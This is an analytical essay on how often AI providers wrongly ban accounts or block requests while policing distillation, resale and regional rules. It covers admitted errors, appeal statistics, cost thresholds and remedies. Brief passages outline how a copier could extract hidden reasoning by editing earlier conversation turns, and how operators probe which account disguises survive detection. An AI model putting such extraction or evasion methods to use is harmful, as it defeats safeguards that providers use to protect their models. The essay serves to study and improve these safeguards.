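No AI company appears to have left a random sample of suspected accounts open, so outsiders have to learn about mistaken bans from company admissions, reversed bans and complaints. Thousands of innocent customers have probably lost access, but no company seems to have publicly admitted mistaking a particular customer for someone copying its model. Such mistakes may be rare, or companies may not tell banned customers what they suspected.

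### Mistakes that companies have admitted

The closest admission came from Anthropic in January 2026 and concerned harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. Some rival harnesses imitated Anthropic's own, Claude Code, so that their users could pay by subscription instead of by the token. Thariq Shihipar, who later explained the hidden mark in Claude Code, wrote on X that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". According to VentureBeat, he acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users in the process, and Anthropic was reversing those bans. Anthropic kept its block on the rival harnesses, which was apparently intentional.

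A reseller that turns a subscription into an API may also have to imitate Claude Code, so a hobbyist with an unofficial harness can look much like a reseller. The episode is therefore good evidence for Thereallo's worry about developers with unusual set-ups. But Anthropic did mean to stop what these developers were doing, even if it didn't think they deserved a ban. It's unclear how many people lost their accounts or how long they waited to get them back.

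OpenAI's clearest admission came on 5 June 2026, when it wrote on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It didn't explain the issue or say how many accounts it had suspended. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a third-party copy of the log, lists 2 hours and 42 minutes between the first notice and the fix.

Some people may have stayed locked out for longer. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, asked why the company was rejecting appeals when a bug had closed accounts the week before. A reply confirmed the bug and suggested a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's support staff wrote that the company may have processed a user's appeal before the broader fix. (The reply dates the suspensions to 5 July, probably a slip for 5 June.)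 Neither user could prove that the bug was the cause, but if that happened, OpenAI may have rejected appeals from people it had suspended by accident.

Companies also admit to mistakes with single requests. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic warns developers that its filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can react to encoded text, long and complicated instructions, and git commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of a program). Such text can resemble an attempt to disguise a forbidden request. Programmers use commit hashes routinely, so a developer doing ordinary work could set off a weapons filter. Anthropic hasn't published a similar list of harmless text that sets off its account bans, and outsiders would have trouble guessing what belongs on one.

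### Bans that companies reversed

In February 2026 Google cut off people who had used their login for its coding tool Antigravity with other developers' software, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said "malicious usage" had degraded the service, according to VentureBeat. At least one of these users had only followed a YouTube video. In *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, this user apologised to Google for breaking a rule they hadn't heard of and promised not to do it again.

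On 27 February, about a week after the first reports, Google restored everyone's access. PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that Mohan had earlier hinted at a return only for "eligible" users. Google kept the rule, and its FAQ now names Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as forbidden tools. Its detection had apparently worked, since people like the YouTube viewer had used forbidden software. Google lifted the penalty but still considered their use a violation, so it would be wrong to count all of these reversals as false positives. The word "malicious" was a mistake, though, at least for the YouTube viewer.

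Anthropic has also suspended whole organisations. On 17 April 2026 it cut off more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The email mentioned a breach of the usage policy but didn't name the rule, and Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. It got its access back after 15 hours. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive quoted by NDTV, wrote, "Apparently, it was a false positive." Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed this or explained the ban, so the trigger remains unknown. It may have been one employee's prompts or something about the company's account as a whole.

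The same month, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, for suspicious activity. It restored the account within hours, after Steinberger posted about the suspension on X and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026). Steinberger works for OpenAI and had been criticising Anthropic, but no public evidence suggests that either fact caused the suspension.

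Molina had also posted on X, and later joked that "Twitter is a service". Tom's Hardware found many people online who said they had been filling in Anthropic's form for months without success. Some of them may have deserved their bans. But a customer with a large audience has a better chance of a quick review, and journalists are more likely to hear about the case, so the best-known reversals are probably faster than usual.

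### Appeals and what they leave out

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of its bans and appeals. The latest come from Anthropic (2026), in *System Trust and Reporting*:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 percent | 0.14 percent |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9 percent | 0.14 percent |
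| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 percent | 0.12 percent |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 percent | 0.37 percent |

The categories may have changed. For late 2024, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, and it used the same wording for early 2025. For late 2025, it added its terms of service and regional rules. The last two rows both use this wider wording, so a change of definition doesn't explain the jump between them.

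In that jump, bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The filters may have become less accurate, or the people reviewing appeals may have become more thorough or more forgiving. If most of the new bans had hit fake accounts that nobody cared about, we would expect a smaller share of banned users to appeal, but that share stayed at about 3.5 percent. This is weak evidence that many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back. (It's weak because a reseller wants its accounts back too.)

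Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in early 2026, or fewer than 4 in every 1,000. This is only a rough minimum for the share of bans that were mistakes, because not every innocent customer appeals and wins. If half of the wrongly banned customers appealed, and half of those appeals succeeded, there would have been 168,000 mistakes, or 1.5 percent of all bans. If only a tenth appealed, with the same success rate, there would have been 840,000 mistakes, or 7.4 percent. Even the minimum isn't certain, since Anthropic may have overturned some correct bans out of leniency, as Google did.

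The total also combines very different kinds of ban. If a few operators had created 10.4 million (an invented figure) of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk as fakes, and all the overturned bans were among the other million, Anthropic would have overturned 4.2 percent of its bans on real people.

The figures are almost useless for judging how often Anthropic's distillation bans are mistaken. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, which is equal to less than 1 percent of its bans in the first half of 2026. The totals would therefore look much the same whether it was right about every one of those accounts or wrong about a third of them. Anthropic could fix this by publishing appeals and overturned bans separately for distillation, resale and location.

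OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* has figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, and reports required by EU law, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. A count of suspensions from the EU reports would include people who never lost access, because OpenAI files warnings to users under "suspension", according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and error. There, OpenAI says that trained staff typically review the violations that can lead to a ban and that a person reviews each appeal, but it gives no error rate for bans. Comparable figures for Google's AI services are hard to find.

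Social media companies overturn a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. In the EU, they overturned 30 percent of 165 million, according to the European Commission. This doesn't mean that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes, because many of the EU cases concern a single post, which a reviewer can reread, while a reviewer of a banned Claude account may have to interpret months of activity.

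Outside review is possible in principle, but it needs evidence that the companies hold. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the platforms couldn't or wouldn't provide the content it needed to judge the decision in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts. An AI company would have even more reason to refuse in a distillation case, because the evidence could reveal how its detection works.

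### Customers who say they were innocent

Many more people have described bans that no company has acknowledged as mistakes. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme writes that about 70 people at the agricultural technology company where they work found one Monday in April 2026 that Anthropic had suspended them all. Each person got an email inviting them to appeal individually, so alpinisme looked for a reason in their own recent activity until they learned from colleagues that the ban covered everyone. The company's administrators had received no warning, and Anthropic still hadn't replied a day and a half later.

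This story resembles Belo's closely enough to be believable. Others are harder to assess. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer who paid €220 a month describes losing access during a programming session, while using Claude to create a CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for Claude Code. The title is the developer's guess at the cause. Anthropic could have acted on something the developer did a week earlier, or on a payment problem.

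A long-standing OpenAI customer reports a similar experience in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*. The customer renewed a subscription on 21 June 2026, lost the account on 25 June and received only automated replies to every appeal. Many others were posting about suspensions at the time. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms that some subscriptions were cancelled by mistake that day, but it doesn't mention suspended accounts. The same fault may have caused this customer's suspension, or it may have been ordinary enforcement that happened on the same day.

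Some stories about bans are false. BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had disowned a viral message in which Claude appeared to tell a user that the company had banned them and reported them to the authorities.

Complaints can show that a kind of mistake happens, but nobody can work out from them how often it does. Before April 2026, a company might not have thought that Anthropic could cut off its whole staff without warning, and now it has good reason to plan for that. Belo and the agricultural company lost about 130 accounts between them, or roughly 1 in 88,000 of Anthropic's bans in that half-year. There may have been no other wrongly banned companies, or thousands whose staff filled in the form and waited. Guilty customers also complain, and resellers have a financial reason to claim they were wronged. Forum readers can't check these claims against the provider's logs, as the provider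 can.

Complaints also can't show whether most of the people flagged are innocent. A lab that loses fraudulent accounts won't publicize it, so even a very accurate detection system would produce a public record full of people who say they did nothing wrong.

### Bans on users in China

On 1 July 2026, Huxiu republished a WeChat post whose author said that Anthropic had banned nearly all of China's Claude users over the previous days. The author had lost one of their two Claude Max accounts and expected to lose the other soon. "Nearly all" was the author's impression, and no count of these bans seems to exist. Anthropic's latest figures end on 30 June, so they may not include many of them.

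These bans look like enforcement of Anthropic's regional rule. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so it can ban a customer in China without suspecting them of copying anything.

People who accept the rule will therefore see few mistakes in the wave, while those who think it is unfair, or justified only as a way to stop copying, will see many harmless customers losing a tool they had paid for. It seems clearest to call the bans enforcement and to keep the word "mistake" for people whom Anthropic wrongly placed in China, such as a student in Toronto whose laptop is still on Shanghai time. The post includes no example of this, though such a large wave could easily have included some.

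A developer in Britain describes a less clear-cut case in *Account Deactivated in Error*. The developer says members of the public use OpenAI's models through the developer's apps, and suspects that OpenAI closed the account because some of them were in restricted countries. The developer couldn't control where all the users were, and offered to add geographic restrictions. If the suspicion is right, OpenAI correctly detected forbidden traffic, but the account holder lived in a permitted country and hadn't known about the problem.

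### Researchers

The best evidence about researchers predates the campaigns against distillation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, which often requires sending prompts that the company forbids.

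Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who showed with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made opening a new account harder. Midjourney suspended researchers more often than the other companies did, while OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its policy.

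Longpre and colleagues call their evidence an "imperfect sample" because it comes from people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out those who decided against it. The second group could be larger, and appeal statistics will never include it. The evidence convincingly shows that companies sometimes suspend real researchers, but not how often, and none of the cases concerns distillation.

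A case closer to the present dispute came in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1, a model that hides its reasoning. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was emailing warnings to people who asked the model about its reasoning. Some users thought that using the phrase "reasoning trace" was enough to trigger one. Marco Figueroa, who ran a bug-bounty programme for AI at Mozilla, received a warning and complained that it hindered safety research. OpenAI threatened to withdraw access to the model after further violations, but it's unclear how many people it warned or whether it carried out the threat. OpenAI's rules prohibited trying to extract the reasoning, so any warning to someone who had only mentioned it was a false positive.

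Longpre and colleagues propose a two-part safe harbour to protect such work. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate any researcher it has penalised wrongly. Universities could help decide who counts as a researcher. A university could approve its own staff and give them access through keys that the company can trace to the university, which would answer for any misuse.

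This proposal would suit distillation detection fairly well. A provider that sees 200,000 repetitive geometry questions arrive through a university's key would know whom to ask about them, and the university would risk its reputation if it lent the key to a reseller. But the proposal protects research that looks for flaws in a system, so the promise as written probably wouldn't cover a doctoral student who generates those questions to train a small model. The promise would have to include that kind of work explicitly, and the provider would then have to decide which models compete with its own.

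Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme now lets security professionals use its models for riskier work, but the company acknowledges that its monitoring may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts its classifiers. Anthropic offers vetted scientists exemptions from its weapons filters.

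These exemptions are more useful to virologists and penetration testers than to people whose research looks like copying, because members of OpenAI's programme must still follow its terms of use. No provider seems to offer researchers a comparable exemption from distillation detection.

### Tor users and shared addresses

Websites have treated Tor users much as AI providers can treat customers of a gateway or reseller. The Tor network hides people's locations by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. A website receives only the address of the last computer, called the exit, and an activist may be using the same exit as someone who is guessing passwords.

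In *Do You See What I See?* (2016), Khattak, Fifield and colleagues measured how often websites block Tor users. They requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit, compared the results with those from ordinary connections, and found that 3.67 percent of the sites blocked Tor users. Some sites had blocked Tor deliberately. Others had automatic systems that responded to abuse from an exit by blocking everyone who used it. The figure covers only home pages, so it misses sites that let Tor users read but not log in.

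A company gateway with one key per employee gives an AI provider much more information for telling users apart than a Tor exit gives a website, though a reseller's pool of shared accounts gives it little. A blocked Tor user can often switch to another exit within seconds, while a banned AI customer may need a new card and phone number to return.

The study's method could be even more useful than the comparison. Khattak and colleagues sent the requests themselves, so they knew how many there were and that they were harmless. Nobody knows this about the requests of people who complain on forums. Researchers could test AI providers the same way by opening 200 accounts, connecting half directly and half through ordinary gateways, running the same harmless research tasks on all of them for a few months, and counting the flags. If the gateway accounts drew ten times as many flags, the critics would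 have the evidence they now lack. The researchers would need the provider's permission first, because cross-account detection is designed to catch groups of new accounts sending the same prompts.

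## What false positives cost, and who pays

Every detection system makes some mistakes, so a provider has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag. Toner told the Senate committee that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A standard rule from decision theory can calculate how much evidence to require, but only if the provider knows how much harm a wrongful flag does and how much harm missed abuse does, and nobody has measured either.

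### How much evidence is enough?

Let p be the probability that a user or request is abusive, C_fp the cost of flagging an innocent one, and C_fn the cost of missing an abusive one. Flagging does harm only if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Leaving the user alone has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is the better choice when p × C_fn is larger than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

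flag if p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing an abuser and flagging an innocent person are equally harmful, the provider should flag anyone whose probability of being an abuser is above 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrong flag, the threshold is 10 percent, and the provider should flag some people who are probably innocent.

In an example with invented costs, an innocent developer whose request is blocked loses two minutes of work, worth $2, and each answer that reaches a copier does $10 of harm. Blocking does less expected harm than answering when the probability that a request comes from a copier is above 2/12, or about 17 percent.

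Suppose a banned innocent developer loses $5,000 of work before getting back in. A copier who isn't banned would make another 1,000 extraction attempts, and the classifier that blocks requests would stop 900 of them. The 100 answers that get through would do $1,000 of harm. A ban therefore prevents more expected harm than it causes only if the probability that the account belongs to a copier is above 5,000/6,000, or 83 percent.

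A ban needs stronger evidence mainly because it harms an innocent user so much more. But C_fn must also measure only the harm that the response would prevent. Without the classifier, all 1,000 attempts would succeed, failing to ban the account would cost $10,000, and the threshold would fall to 33 percent. If the copier can replace a banned account the same day, the ban prevents almost nothing, and the threshold rises towards 100 percent. Banning one account at a time is then hardly ever worth the risk to innocent users, though banning the whole network might be.

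Anthropic openly chose a low threshold for triggering Fable's safeguards. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, describes the launch safeguards as "deliberately conservative", including those against hacking, biology misuse and reasoning extraction. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI expects Anthropic to reduce false alarms while keeping its aggressive approach.

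The rule assumes that the provider weighs everyone's costs, which it has little reason to do. If the wrongly banned developer was paying $100 a month and never comes back, the provider loses $1,200 a year in revenue, not $5,000. A provider that counted only its own loss would ban at 55 percent instead of 83. Some of the harm from a copied model, such as a cyberattack that the original would have refused to help with, falls on the public, and ignoring that harm would make a provider ban too rarely. For purely commercial copying, though, the provider bears most of the loss from a miss and the user bears most of the loss from a wrong flag, so the provider will probably flag too readily.

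### Lost work and unfinished research

Lost working time can easily cost more than the subscription. Suppose a company with 60 accounts, about as many as Belo had, loses access to Claude for a day, and each person loses two hours of work worth $80 an hour. That costs the company $9,600. If it pays $100 a month per account, its refund for the day would be about $200.

Blocked requests do less harm, but they can be awkward to fix. Bricken and colleagues explain that sending the same request again triggers the same block, because the refused text is still in the conversation. A developer can have Opus answer instead, but in June no setting did this for a whole account, so developers had to request it in every call, including calls from retry buttons and any helper agents.

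Researchers who are wrongly flagged can lose an experiment as well as time, because providers retire models. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A doctoral student who was studying that model, lost an account in early October and waited two months for an appeal would have been unable to finish the experiment. When Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August, it let researchers request continued access through its External Researcher Access Program, but a student suspected of copying might have trouble getting in.

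Some research never starts because people who expect a ban choose another topic or model. Those projects are easy to leave out of C_fp.

### Who has to prove their identity

In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Fraudsters had exploited these routes most, probably for the discounts and free credit, though Anthropic didn't say why. The tighter checks therefore make sense for detection, but they put extra paperwork on students, researchers and young companies, who can usually spare less time and money for it than a bank can.

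Identity checks are cheap for the provider. *The Hydra Account Problem*, an article by Didit, which sells such checks, gives a price of $0.33 for checking a document, confirming that a live person is present and matching the face. If an honest user spends ten minutes on the check and their time is worth $30 an hour, it costs them $5, about fifteen times as much. Didit calls checking everyone "a growth tax" and advises providers to check people according to risk, for example before granting a large quota or after a behavioural alert. Although Didit is a vendor, following its advice would mean buying fewer checks.

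The threshold rule mostly supports Didit. If every honest user can pass for $5 and no copier can pass, a check that prevents $1,000 of harm is worthwhile whenever the probability of abuse exceeds 0.5 percent. But some honest people have no suitable document or won't send their passport to an AI company, and for them a failed check is as bad as a ban. If 5 percent of honest users lose $5,000 each this way, the average cost per honest user rises to $255 and the threshold to 20 percent. Offering another way to pass, such as a letter from a university, could make checks much easier to justify.

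Security professionals who want fewer interruptions from Anthropic's hacking safeguards can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic, applicants must provide details of themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to certain security controls. Someone who looks for bugs at weekends may have no organisation to name. The programme has had three levels of access since 6 October, and it excludes people on the free plan (Anthropic, 2026). In April, SC Media also reported complaints that a general usage-policy filter didn't recognise approved exemptions when people used the API.

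### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic's October account of its defences included a cost it had recently passed on to users. In June, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Claude had written anything. Since 24 September, it has charged for such requests in the biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction categories. The condition that the error rate must be below 0.1 percent comes from 许's report, as the release notes don't give a rate.

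Requests that the hacking classifier blocks before any output are still free. A security engineer therefore pays nothing for a mistaken refusal, but a drug designer pays for one, even though Anthropic warns biologists to expect many blocks.

Most people lose little money to false positives. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so a blocked request containing 50,000 tokens of code costs at most 20 cents. A developer who sends 1,000 such requests a month and has one wrongly blocked loses up to 20 cents. A researcher who sends the same number, but whose work triggers a block one time in twenty, loses up to $10.

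Anthropic wants the charge to discourage repeated attempts, but it is also a weak deterrent. The lab that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid about $48 for 12,000 refusals of 1,000-token prompts. A million blocked prompts of 5,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, a small expense for a large AI company.

The larger problem is that charging for refusals weakens Anthropic's incentive to avoid false positives. When refusals were free, Anthropic lost the fee for every request it wrongly blocked, along with the computing it had already used. Now the customer covers both, which removes one of the few costs Anthropic bore directly for its own mistakes. Refunding customers after a successful complaint would restore that cost.

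### Preserved thinking

Preserved thinking, Anthropic's restriction on editing earlier parts of a conversation, imposes a different kind of burden. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so Claude can build on its earlier work. A copier could change the part of the conversation that precedes the block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning.

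Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains how the API now prevents this. The API checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If any of these has changed, the request fails with an error, unless the developer has chosen to continue without the affected reasoning.

Plenty of legitimate software edits old messages. A long programming session can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many programs replace the oldest messages with a summary. Anthropic thinks this is the most likely reason a developer would need changes. Other programs insert reminders or swap tools partway through a session.

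Anthropic now offers its own ways to summarise and to change tools, and suggests using Claude Code to search a developer's program for the problem. Dropping the reasoning is quicker to set up but can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on Opus 5.5.

Developers who remove sensitive information from a conversation can now also lose Claude's later reasoning. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, tells developers who delete a password or personal data to delete every block of reasoning after the first place it appears, so Claude has to work without that reasoning. Researchers who alter a conversation to see how a model's later answers change lose reasoning in the same way.

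With preserved thinking, the API applies the same test to honest developers and copiers, so nobody has to estimate the probability of abuse and nobody is wrongly accused. Everyone whose software edits its history bears a small loss, rather than a few mistaken suspects bearing a large one. People who use Claude Code or Claude's own apps don't have to change anything, so the work falls on those who build their own tools, including many of the developers Thereallo worried about.

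For most of them, this is still better than stricter bans. They get an error message that identifies the problem, and fixing it might take a day or two, while an appeal might take months. Anthropic also notes that unchanged conversations let the API reuse text it has already processed, which makes requests cheaper and faster. The burden isn't quite equal, though. Older accounts are exempt on several models, so a new research group has to rewrite software that an older group can leave alone.

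### What a missed copier costs

Providers and American agencies describe several harms from missed abuse, including the loss of safeguards. Anthropic warned in February that foreign labs could use copied models in military, intelligence and surveillance systems. If a lab publishes its copy, no government can control where it spreads. Anthropic also argued that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports by giving Chinese labs another way to catch up.

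The commercial harm is simpler. Anthropic wrote in October that overseas labs have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American ones. The security agencies describe distillation as the core of several Chinese companies' strategy, which also implies a large loss.

Critics doubt the size of these harms more than their existence. Lambert and Beren question how much Chinese labs depend on distillation, and Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that reasonable people disagree about how much ability distillation transfers.

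LawAI, a legal research group, questions the word "theft". It thinks distillation, as the AI companies describe it, is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim under current American law. It considers false identities the more serious legal question. That is a reason to treat a network of fake customers differently from a student who breaks the same contract term under their own name, though it doesn't make the competitive loss from distillation any smaller.

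The earlier example shows how much this disagreement matters. Here are its thresholds for three different estimates of the harm from one copied answer, with everything else unchanged:

| Harm from one copied answer | Block the request above | Ban the account above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 67 percent | 98 percent |
| $10 | 17 percent | 83 percent |
| $100 | 2 percent | 33 percent |

A ban needs stronger evidence in every row. But two people who agree that an account has a 50 percent chance of belonging to a copier could still disagree about banning it if one thinks distillation does ten times as much harm as the other does. The harm also depends on who collects the answers. A thousand answers used to train a student's small model do the provider almost no harm, but the same thousand may be part of a dataset of millions at a rival company.

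### The revenue Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's refusal to serve distillers is some evidence that it believes its own warnings. 许 reports that the company gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens, but doesn't say how much. At Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, one trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million, and five trillion would bring in $20 million to $100 million.

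The real loss was probably smaller. Many distillers used subscriptions, free credits or stolen cards, which bring in less than list price. Repeated input also gets a large discount. And refusing the distillers freed computing capacity that Anthropic could sell to someone else.

We can infer little from this forgone revenue about whether a copied answer does $1 or $100 of harm. An exchange of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Lambert assumed, would bring in at most 20 to 50 cents, so turning it away suggests only that Anthropic expects more harm than that. The forgone revenue isn't a cost of false positives either, because Anthropic counted only customers it believed to be distillers. Honest customers whom it turned away by mistake bore losses of their own.

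### Which remedies help honest users most?

A good remedy helps innocent users a lot and copiers very little. These are rough judgements about the main options:

| Remedy | Who benefits most | What a copier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notice of a block | Anyone who would otherwise trust a weakened answer | A signal for testing new wordings |
| Stated reason for a ban | Honest users preparing an appeal | A hint about which disguise failed |
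| Fast appeals | People whose work depends on one account | Little, unless access returns during the review |
| Refunds | People whose ordinary work triggers many blocks | Nothing, if a reviewer approves each one |
| Graded responses | Users with weak evidence against them | More time before a ban |
| Verified research access | Researchers whose work resembles copying | A valuable identity to fake or borrow |
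| Error rates by user group | Groups with unusually many mistakes | Very little |

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for bans than for Fable's hidden safeguard, which Anthropic defended on the grounds that copiers learn from what they see. An operator with 5,000 accounts can change the payment method on some and the network address on others, then see which survive. An honest customer with one account can't experiment, so withholding the reason hurts that customer more. The API already names a category for most blocked requests, and providers could also say whether a ban was for location, payment, resale or suspected distillation. A student in Toronto banned over location would then know to send proof of address instead of an essay about their prompts.

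**Appeals** are expensive to review, but not prohibitively so. Anthropic received 398,000 in the first half of 2026. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 200 people working full-time for six months and cost about $10 million at $50 an hour. Copiers could increase the number by appealing every ban, so it would make sense to review appeals from old accounts and whole organisations first. These usually have the most to lose, and copiers can't quickly create accounts that are years old.

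Graded responses matter most for gateways, where one customer's behaviour can get everyone else cut off. On 20 October Anthropic launched user profiles, which let a platform, gateway or seller of API access state which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict one customer instead of the whole organisation. The next day it began letting operators see which of their customers it had restricted or banned. If a gateway with 5,000 customers unknowingly serves one lab that is copying Claude, user profiles could reduce the number who lose access from 5,000 to one.

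A dishonest operator could abuse the feature by spreading a lab's traffic over hundreds of invented customers and giving them up one by one, so Anthropic will still need to ban some gateways outright. But an honest operator now has a practical way to protect its other customers, which helps people with unusual set-ups more than a slightly better classifier would.

Verified research access would help the people critics worry about most, but it would also be the easiest remedy to exploit, because fraudsters already use educational and research routes. A provider could limit the damage by giving each project a fixed quota and asking a named person at a university to take responsibility for it. A quota of 200,000 exchanges would be generous for many doctoral projects but would have covered less than 1 percent of Alibaba's campaign between April and June.

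The industry hasn't agreed on anything like this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its February brief that companies need to address distillation "without impeding legitimate research and development activities", but the brief describes methods of copying and recommends no particular controls. Its definition of authorised distillation covers work inside a company and models with a permissive open-source licence. It doesn't mention universities that get a provider's permission to train on a closed model's answers, which is the arrangement a research programme would need. A common standard would save these universities from applying to each provider separately.

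Publishing error rates by user group would give a provider a reason to reduce errors for the groups it wrongly flags most often, though it wouldn't restore anyone's account. The provider could estimate these rates by having people review a few thousand flags on verified researchers, gateway customers and everyone else. Someone trying to copy the model might use the figures to decide whom to pose as, such as chemists if the classifier rarely blocks them, but a large campaign would still need several thousand accounts that could pass as chemists' accounts.
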